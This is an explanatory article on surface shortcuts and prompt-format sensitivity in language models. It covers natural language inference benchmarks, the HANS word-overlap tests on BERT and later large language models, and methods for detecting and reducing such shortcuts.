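# Surface shortcuts and prompt-format sensitivity in language models

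## Language inference tests, prompts and benchmark scores

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what a model can do, and they tend to read a high score as a sign of a general ability such as reasoning. Surface shortcuts and prompt-format sensitivity both make that reading less reliable. A model takes a surface shortcut when it reaches right answers through a superficial feature of the question, such as words that two sentences share. It is sensitive to prompt format when its answers change with layout details that carry no meaning.

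In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. A model that only checks for shared words will infer "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor", and all four models, including the then leading BERT, mostly accepted inferences of this kind. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave similar sentence pairs to T0++, a model built to follow written instructions, but asked it "Is that grammatically correct?" T0++ still sorted 78% of the pairs correctly by whether the first sentence supports the second, the same accuracy as when the prompt asked for that. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that deleting the colons after "passage"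 and "answer" in a prompt that asks for the type of stereotype in a short text raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, from 4.3% to 82.6%.

These models are now several generations old, and the figures describe them alone.

### Natural language inference

The doctor case and the grammar case both come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" to explain the usual three labels to their paid writers. With that caption as the premise, "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true, so its label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch"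 is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. Many tests merge neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment, which leaves a yes-or-no question.

Entailment is looser here than in logic, where the hypothesis must hold in every situation where the premise does. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) recounts that the guidelines for an early series of tests, called "recognizing textual entailment" (RTE), told annotators to accept an inference that is very probable but not certain. Many researchers use the terms RTE and NLI interchangeably. Some pairs have no settled label. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by having both sentences describe one photo, and they collected five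 judgments on about a tenth of their pairs. All five agreed for 58% of those pairs. So when a model scores slightly below perfect, some of the official labels it missed may reflect defensible readings.

Language inference is a rather artificial exercise, but it became the usual testing ground partly for theoretical reasons and partly for practical ones. Bowman and colleagues held that entailment and contradiction are central to all aspects of meaning in natural language, from single words to whole texts. Poliak points out that translation, question answering and information extraction all depend on inference. The organisers of the RTE tests drew sentence pairs from such applications so that they could use one format to compare systems built for different jobs.

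FraCaS, a suite that linguists wrote by hand in the 1990s, has only about 350 items, far too few to train a neural network. The later Stanford corpus of Bowman and colleagues (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) added MultiNLI (MNLI), with 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. MNLI and RTE became parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE, collections of language tests that developers of models such as BERT and T5 used to support claims that their models were the best.

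NLI has since lost that position. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that among the papers announcing big language models, only the one for GPT-3 had reported an NLI score. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) still describes NLI as a standard benchmark for reasoning, however. NLI also appeals to researchers who study prompts, because people find the task intuitive even though hardly anyone is trained to label entailments. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced the T0 family of models, gives this as the reason for keeping every NLI dataset out of T0's training, so that NLI could serve as a task the model had never practised.

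### Fine-tuning, instruction tuning and worked examples

A model first learns to predict words across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. There are several ways to then get it to label a pair of sentences.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. McCoy and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on MNLI. The training examples need not state the task in words. Webson and Pavlick compare this to showing a person two sentences, asking for a 0 or a 1, and rewarding correct answers, so the person must work out the task from the rewards.

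Prompting puts the task into the text that the model receives. A pretrained model can sometimes continue such a text sensibly, but it hasn't been specifically trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning adds that training. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took more than 60 datasets, wrote ten templates for each, most of them describing the task in ordinary language, and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. To test it on inference, they trained a version with no inference data and no paraphrase data, which they thought too similar. Instruction tuning changes the model's weights, as other fine-tuning does, but its aim is a model that can carry out instructions for tasks outside its training. T0 and T0++ are instruction-tuned models from the same period.

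Zero-shot testing gives the model no worked examples, and few-shot testing gives it a few, but researchers use "few-shot" for two different procedures. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, puts the examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 of them, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Sclar and colleagues also put examples in the prompt, one or five at a time. Webson and Pavlick did so only for GPT-3. They briefly trained their smaller models on 4 to 256 examples and called that "few-shot" too. A "16-shot" score may therefore come from a model that had 16 worked examples in its prompt or from one that was trained on them. The grammar case is more striking because it was zero-shot. T0++ had no examples to imitate and no training on inference data, and its only instruction named the wrong task.

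### The parts of a prompt

Here is one NLI item as a complete zero-shot prompt, built from the caption about the dogs:

```
Decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Answer yes or no.
Premise: Two dogs are running through a field.
Hypothesis: There are animals outdoors.
Answer:
```

| Part | In this prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The opening line |
| Item | The two sentences about the dogs and the animals |
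| Descriptors | "Premise", "Hypothesis", "Answer" |
| Separators and spacing | The colon and space after each descriptor; the line breaks |
| Answer slot | The empty place after the last colon |
| Target words | "yes" for entailment, "no" for non-entailment |

The template is the text that stays the same for every question in the test while the premise and hypothesis change. It consists of the instruction, the descriptors and the punctuation. Target words are the words the model must output to stand for each class. A GPT-3-style few-shot prompt contains several solved items in the same layout before the one to be solved.

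Templates vary a good deal. One in the T0 paper has no descriptors and simply asks whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis is also true, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as target words for the three labels. What they have in common is a scheme that *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) set out for models that fill in a blank. A function *T* (the "pattern") turns an item *x* into text with a gap. A second function *v* (the "verbalizer") assigns each label *y* a word. The model's prediction is then the label whose word best fits the gap:

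$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; P\big(v(y) \mid T(x)\big)$$

An experimenter can separately change the formula's item *x*, template *T* and target words *v*. The model receives only the string *T(x)*, which need not contain the label "entailment". Webson and Pavlick treat a prompt as one template together with one set of target words, so swapping "yes" and "no" for "true" and "false" produces a different prompt.

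Prompt format covers the features of a prompt that can vary without changing its meaning, such as separators, spacing, capitalization and the labels on answer options. Sclar and colleagues wrote a formal grammar to generate prompts that differ only in format. It can change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE :" but can't replace "passage" with "text", because a synonym could shift the meaning slightly.

### Two ways to score an answer

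A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the tester has to turn those probabilities into a label.

Likelihood scoring compares the permitted answers directly. The tester appends each option to the prompt and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. In the notation of *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), slightly simplified, an option *y* with ℓ tokens receives the score

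$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p\,(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where *x* is the prompt. The highest score counts as the model's answer, and the model never writes anything. When the options are single words such as "yes" and "no", the sum usually has one term. With longer options, every further token can only lower the total, which favours short answers, so many testers divide by the number of tokens. The GPT-3 paper does this for most tasks. For a few it instead divides the option's probability by the probability of the same option after a bare "Answer:", to correct for phrases that are likely in any context.

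Wei and colleagues describe a weakness in comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.30, "yes" 0.25 and "certainly" 0.20, likelihood scoring selects "no", even though the two words that mean yes total 0.45. They addressed this by listing the permitted answers at the end of the prompt.

The alternative is to let the model write a response and then use a rule to extract the answer. Sclar and colleagues checked whether the output began with the expected answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes a strict mode, where the model must reply with "Final answer:" and the answer, from a free mode that permits any wording. A strict rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model phrased it. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that requires the chosen letter inside a special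 tag, acknowledges that its scores may mix knowledge with skill at following fine-grained instructions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the extraction rule as part of the benchmark's definition, which seems right because using different rules on the same questions makes them different tests.

The choice of method often depends on access, because likelihood scoring needs the model's probabilities and several commercial developers do not release them. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore scores open-weight models by likelihood and closed ones by their written answers, so its comparison of open and closed models also compares two scoring methods. Likelihood scoring is still common for base models, which have had only pretraining and may not reply in a usable form; *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) uses it for all of its multiple-choice tasks. It is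 much less suited to models that write out their reasoning before the final answer (a chain of thought), because a score taken directly after the prompt leaves no room for that reasoning.

### Shortcuts, instructions and stability

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could learn to use shape, which is the intended solution, or position, and it learned to use position. Only pictures with the shapes in unfamiliar corners can reveal this, because both rules give the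 same answers on new pictures with the training arrangement.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, only some of the rules that fit the training data also work on new data of the same kind and so score well on an ordinary benchmark. These rules include both shortcuts and the intended solution, but only the intended solution keeps working when the data change systematically.

The same reasoning applies to NLI. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails that the actor paid the judge, so a shared-word rule and a correct reading of the grammar both give the right label. The two give different labels for the pair about the doctor and the actor, and McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, on that principle.

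A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data in which a feature irrelevant to the task goes together with the answer. It becomes a shortcut only if a model bases its decisions on that feature. Which features are irrelevant depends on the task. For example, using the background of a photo is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but the background is good evidence if the task is to classify them by habitat.

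Shared words, wrong instructions and missing colons raise three separate questions, which call for different experiments and should not be combined into one complaint that models do not understand what they read.

An experimenter can test which cue a model uses by changing the sentences so that the cue suggests the wrong label. The model should still give the correct label. The experimenter can test whether a model follows its instruction by keeping the sentences and changing the request, which should change the answers. In the grammar case, all the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered "yes" every time. The experimenter can test whether an answer is stable by changing only the format, which should not change the answer.

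Success on one count is therefore weak evidence of success on the others. A model that says "yes" to everything is perfectly stable. A model that strictly followed a shared-word rule would also give the same answers after a colon was removed from the prompt, but it would still get the doctor and the actor wrong. T0++ did well at inference while disregarding the question in its prompt, and Webson and Pavlick warn that equal scores under good and bad instructions have more than one possible explanation. A person who understands an instruction perfectly may do no better with it than without it, either because the task is too hard or because they choose to ignore the instruction. In the colon case, 4.3% is plainly a poor estimate of how well Llama-2-7B could classify stereotypes, since the same weights reached 82.6% on the same task. The higher score doesn't show which features of the passages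 produced the right answers.

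## Word-overlap and sentence-structure shortcuts in inference models

SNLI and MNLI contain surface cues besides shared words, and some of these help a classifier predict the label even when it never receives the premise.

### Cues left by the people who wrote the data

To build SNLI and MNLI, researchers showed paid writers a premise and asked them for three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that writers in a hurry fall back on habits that give the label away. They tested this by training fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, a classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which scores 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. FastText scored 67% on SNLI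 and about 53% on MNLI.

To find the words responsible, they calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word *w* and label *y*, which is high when the two occur together more often than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction, presumably because negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it. So were "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the SNLI photos show dogs. Neutral hypotheses often add a detail or a reason, with words like "tall" and "because". Entailed ones use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have planted some of these habits. In the two-dogs example given to SNLI's writers, the entailed sentence contains "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral one contains "to catch a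 stick".

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, but no better on the other four. The largest relative gain was on SNLI, where it scored 69%. Hurried writers can't fully explain these results, because the network also scored 87% without the premises on a dataset that a program had generated from older linguistic annotations. The best published result with the premises was 81% at the time. Researchers still run this test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds its hypothesis-only classifier on ELECTRA, a pretrained model.

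A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains a spurious correlation, but not whether models that see both sentences use it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only fastText classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The best of three full NLI models scored 93% on the easy SNLI pairs and 73% on the hard ones, and 88% and 64% on MNLI. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The drop is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a model could also label easy pairs correctly through real inference, such as inferring from the presence of a dog that there is an animal.

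Stronger evidence would come from pairs on which the cue and the correct label disagree. A statistic from Gururangan and colleagues suggests where to look for them. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones.

### Three shortcuts based on shared words

McCoy and colleagues turned that regularity into three precise rules. The lexical overlap shortcut assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The subsequence shortcut assumes that it entails any unbroken string of its words. The constituent shortcut assumes that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. All three often work:

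| Shortcut | Gives the right label | Gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

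The three rules are nested, because a complete clause in the premise is also an unbroken string, and an unbroken string contains only words from the premise. "The actor slept" is a complete clause in its premise, so it satisfies all three. "The lawyer danced" satisfies only the overlap and subsequence rules, because in its premise "the lawyer" is part of the phrase "near the lawyer" and it is the senator who danced. The swapped sentence about the doctors and the lawyer satisfies only the overlap rule.

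McCoy and colleagues expected models to adopt these rules because MNLI rewards them. They counted the training pairs that satisfy each rule. Because of the nesting, the overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts:

| Shortcut | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it | Share on which it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
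| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Of the 261 pairs that count against the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves only 128 pairs that clearly count against the rule, about one in 3,000 of the 392,702 pairs in the training set.

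### How HANS works and what it found

For each shortcut tested in HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence patterns, which they call templates (unrelated to prompt templates). The shortcut gives the right label in five patterns and the wrong label in the other five, so the cases where it fails, which are rare in MNLI, make up half the test. One subsequence pattern runs noun, preposition, noun, verb, and produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The researchers generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern, or 10,000 per shortcut and 30,000 in all.

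Several controls rule out other explanations. The pairs for a broad rule never satisfy a narrower one, so no overlap pair is also a subsequence pair. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs it appears with. Otherwise, given the premise "The student read the book", a model could reject the hypothesis "The book read the student" just because books don't read. To recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a model must know that a clause can follow "believed". McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction used in the test.

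Every HANS pair satisfies the overlap rule, so a model that follows the rule will always answer "entailment" and score exactly 50%. The same rule is right on 89% of the MNLI pairs it covers. The difference comes entirely from the share of covered pairs in each dataset whose correct label is "entailment". An overall HANS score is therefore hard to interpret without separate scores for each correct label.

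Besides BERT, McCoy and colleagues chose three models that represent sentences in different ways. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order. ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a grammatical parse. They trained all four on MNLI, and on HANS they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. The column for all of HANS averages its six groups of pairs:

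| Model | MNLI | All of HANS | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment, overlap | Non-entailment, subsequence | Non-entailment, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 50% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 50% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 51% | 95% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 55% | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would get half of the non-entailment pairs right. All four models did far worse, as expected if they were following the shortcuts rather than answering at random.

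BERT's accuracy on overlap pairs was 16% overall but varied widely by pattern. It got 39% right when the premise joins two nouns with "and", as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% when the hypothesis swaps subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", and 0% on passives. The 39% partly reflects a general reluctance to answer "entailment" for sentences with "and". BERT gave that answer for only 77% of the "and" pairs where it was correct, and for 61% of those where it was wrong.

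To check whether HANS is simply too hard or too odd, McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from three linguists who had not heard of the project and from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The linguists averaged 97%. The Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of the 200 participants for failing at least one trivially easy control question. An earlier study had found 92% for workers from the same marketplace on MNLI. Some of the sentences mislead people. In an older experiment, some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin.

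HANS is therefore harder for people than MNLI, but people's errors follow a different pattern from the models' errors. The workers scored 75% when the right answer was "entailment" and 77% when it was "non-entailment", while BERT scored 97% and 12%. The shortcuts would produce such a large gap between BERT's two scores, but general difficulty would not.

### Architecture, training data or chance

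The failure could come from the models' design or from their training on MNLI, and the results above give some support to each explanation. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same data, so design matters. But BERT does well at tasks such as matching a verb to its subject, which require some ability to tell subjects from objects. It seems to have had the information it needed for the swapped sentences but not applied it to inference.

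McCoy and colleagues tested the role of the training data by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size. The new pairs used the same thirty patterns as HANS but none of its test items. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%, so the designs of these three models did not make the task impossible. DA reached only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs because its design ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge". The extra data barely changed BERT's MNLI accuracy (84.4% against 84.1%) but lowered DA's by six points and SPINN's by three.

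A score of 100% after practice on the same thirty patterns may just mean that the model memorised them. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment five times, each time leaving six patterns out of the added data and testing on those six. Some of what BERT learned carried over, and it got every swapped sentence right without having practised that pattern, up from 0%. But when the added data included only one kind of passive, either those that entail their hypotheses or those that don't, BERT got 0% of the other kind right. It had most likely learned a new shortcut, which was to give every passive premise whichever label it had seen with passives in the added data.

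The improvement also transferred only partly to a different test, which another team built from sentences that compare two things ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"). BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

Chance also plays a part. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. On MNLI the runs were nearly identical, with scores between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93% of the labels on average. On HANS they were not:

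| Non-entailment pairs in HANS | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 24% | 13% |

BERT's 0% on swapped sentences in 2019 was partly bad luck, since these runs averaged 19%. A team whose run scored 66% might have reported that BERT had some grasp of who did what to whom. Luck doesn't explain the failure on passives, because no run got more than 4% of them right.

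McCoy, Min and Linzen attribute the variation to where training stops. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its error, and it stops near a local minimum, a setting that small changes cannot improve. MNLI probably allows many such minima with about the same error, some producing models that use sentence structure and others producing models that ignore it, so small chance differences decide where a run ends up. Later work on the same 100 models supports this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that do well on overlap pairs and the runs that fail lie in separate basins, regions of low error with higher error between them.

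The training data did not determine which rule a model learned. The model's design made some rules more likely than others, and among models with BERT's design, much of the remaining difference was due to chance. MNLI scores alone are not enough to distinguish these 100 models.

### Removing shortcuts from fine-tuned models

Adding HANS-like pairs works only when the shortcut is already known. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) set out to identify shortcuts automatically. They published their method in August 2026 but tested it on older models, the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa (a successor to BERT with stronger pretraining), because earlier work had established which shortcuts these two models use.

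GPT-4o, a large language model, first reads batches of MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example by checking whether the two sentences share more than half of the shorter one's words. Statistical tests then identify the patterns associated with a label and check the association again on held-out pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten of the 625 candidates, including three versions of word overlap, which point to entailment, and negation in the hypothesis, which points to contradiction.

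These features occur far more often than the strict rules behind HANS. Only 2,419 training pairs, about 0.6% of MNLI, have a hypothesis made up entirely of premise words. In UNMASK's sample, 39% of the entailed pairs pass the more-than-half test, and 54% of all pairs that pass it are entailed, compared with a base rate of one in three. A model could therefore easily learn to treat overlap as a matter of degree, and the HANS examples have the highest degree of overlap.

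UNMASK then tests causally whether a classifier uses each feature. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove a feature without changing the correct label. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label, and the code confirms that the feature is gone. If the classifier relies on the feature, removing it should lower the probability the classifier assigns to the associated label. For BERT, removing each of the three overlap features lowered this probability by an average of 11 to 15 percentage points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered it by 8. Nine of the ten features passed the test on BERT, and six passed on RoBERTa.

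These drops are upper limits on each feature's effect, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, because an edit that removes shared words also changes other things about a sentence, and UNMASK removes features together when they co-occur. In their check of 50 edited NLI pairs, five no longer clearly had the original label.

The feature that failed the test on both models combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the ten features, it had the strongest association with contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure to show that a strong correlation need not become a shortcut. That is true in principle, but the test may have been too small to detect the effect. It used only 27 edited pairs, and the average drop was 7 points, about the same as for ordinary negation.

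To weaken the shortcuts, the most successful method trains a second, very simple model that receives only the verified features. During training it combines that model's predictions with the main model's (a "product of experts"), so the main model has less to gain from examples that the features already solve. It also gives more weight to uncommon combinations of feature and label, such as high overlap without entailment. The results on HANS, averaged over three runs, were:

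| Model and training | All of HANS | Non-entailment, overlap | Non-entailment, subsequence | Non-entailment, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 52% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| BERT, debiased | 65% | 55% | 19% | 35% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74% | 81% | 30% | 41% |
| RoBERTa, debiased | 79% | 90% | 40% | 55% |

With this method, BERT gained almost 13 points on HANS without training on any HANS-like pairs, and it lost no more than 1.2 points on MNLI's matched test set. Its HANS score was still well below the 100% that training on such pairs had produced in 2019, which suggests that much of that 100% depended on learning the test's own patterns. BERT's debiased score on overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 19 points across the three runs, so the 55% is only a rough estimate.

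Before any debiasing, RoBERTa classified 81% of the non-entailed overlap pairs correctly, compared with 10% for BERT. Better pretraining improved accuracy on these pairs more than the best debiasing method did. It helped much less with the other two shortcuts, on which RoBERTa without debiasing still scored below chance.

LEACE, another method in the comparison, mathematically erases the chosen features from a model's internal representation. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs to 95%, but accuracy on the entailed pairs fell to 59%, while all the other methods stayed above 97%. Much of the apparent gain came from answering "non-entailment" more often, so one should look at both halves of HANS.

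### Checking a new dataset for overlap cues

The alternative to repairing models is to build datasets with fewer shortcuts. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SEA-NLI* with 2,160 NLI pairs about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries. GPT-5.2 wrote the pairs and native speakers reviewed them. The instructions to GPT-5.2 address many of the problems found since 2018. They forbid high word overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis, and contradictions that merely add "not". They also require that the three hypotheses for a premise differ in length by at most four words.

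These instructions were not enough, so Chomphooyod and colleagues also discarded any pair that either a simple word-based classifier or DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI model without much knowledge of the region, could label correctly. Only 2% of the pairs passed the first round, and these became the "normal" set of 1,443 pairs. GPT-5.2 rewrote the rejected pairs under stricter instructions, and the ones that then passed became the "hard" set of 717.

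To check for overlap cues, they measured how many words each premise and hypothesis share, as a fraction of all the different words in the two. They then applied a fixed rule that labels high overlap as entailment, medium overlap as contradiction and low overlap as neutral. They did the same with the length of the hypothesis, from longest to shortest. The scores are weighted F1, a measure that combines how many of a label's pairs a rule finds with how often it is right when it gives that label:

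| Rule | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 57% | 54% | 40% |
| Hypothesis length | 51% | 39% | 54% |

On the hard set, the overlap rule scores fairly close to the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among three equally common labels. On the normal set it scores 54%, only three points less than before filtering. Two thirds of the dataset by Chomphooyod and colleagues still has a clear overlap cue, although they write that they found no patterns that would give models a shortcut.

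The hypothesis-only check by Chomphooyod and colleagues is weaker than the tests of 2018. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses alone, so it could learn any cues in them. Chomphooyod and colleagues instead prompted two large language models that had not been trained on SEA-NLI, and these scored between 21% and 29%. Such low scores may only reflect how a sensible model responds when the premise is missing. A model that always answered "neutral" would score about 17% on a balanced set, however many cues the hypotheses contained.

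The length rule did better on the hard set than it had before any filtering. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of entailment pairs in that set. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that filtering can create new cues in this way. For example, if one deletes every contradiction that contains "no", every remaining pair with that word is neutral or entailed, so the word is still a cue.

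## Shortcut use in large language models

BERT failed on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, a dataset in which the overlap shortcuts nearly always give the right answer. Many large language models also used these shortcuts when prompted, even without such fine-tuning, although their earlier training may have included some NLI pairs.

### HANS pairs as prompts

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, all now several generations old, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini-Pro and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA2-Chat. Their test collection, Shortcut Suite, covers six shortcuts. It uses 3,000 pairs from HANS, half of them entailed, for each of the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent shortcuts. For the other three, Yuan and colleagues altered 3,000 MNLI pairs by adding phrases with negation words to the hypothesis, inserting irrelevant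 phrases at different positions, or using a program to rewrite the premise in the style of the Bible.

They prompted each model in four ways: with the bare question, with three solved MNLI examples, with a request to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought), and with both. The table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs for the bare question. The first figure in each cell is for entailed pairs and the second for non-entailed pairs:

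| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 75.4% / 41.7% | 82.4% / 25.5% | 79.4% / 14.6% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 76.9% / 40.0% | 72.8% / 46.4% | 60.6% / 25.4% |
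| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 66.9% / 40.7% | 61.6% / 53.8% | 77.8% / 34.9% |

GPT-4 made no mistakes on the non-entailed overlap pairs, which include the swapped subjects and objects that BERT got wrong. It still accepted about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and a fifth of the constituent pairs as entailed. LLaMA2-Chat-13B rejected only 6% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and fewer than 1% of the constituent pairs, so it did about as badly as BERT.

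Such errors can come from the shared words or from a general bias toward answering "entailment". LLaMA2-Chat-13B also overused that answer on unaltered MNLI pairs, so shared words probably explain only part of its failure. But a fixed bias doesn't explain why it rejected 42% of the overlap pairs and only 6% of the subsequence pairs. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias and rejected about half of the hypotheses that do follow, so its high scores on non-entailed pairs are weak evidence that it interpreted the grammar correctly.

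Yuan and colleagues report that larger models rely more on shortcuts. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) draw the same conclusion from several studies. In Shortcut Suite, the effect of model size depends on the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, the largest LLaMA2-Chat model did better than the smallest on two of the three non-entailed sets and about equally well on the third. When the prompt also included three solved examples, the order reversed, with the smallest model rejecting 75% of the non-entailed overlap pairs and the largest only 4%.

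The solved examples may have taught a shortcut. Song and colleagues call shortcuts learned from such examples "acquired" and those learned in training "instinctive". Three random MNLI examples lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs from 40% to 9% and raised it on entailed ones from 68% to 97%. With examples from the HANS sets instead, accuracy was 35% on non-entailed pairs and 82% on entailed ones. Yuan and colleagues judge this still worse than giving no examples, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's average accuracy across entailed and non-entailed pairs was higher with the HANS examples than without any on all three HANS sets.

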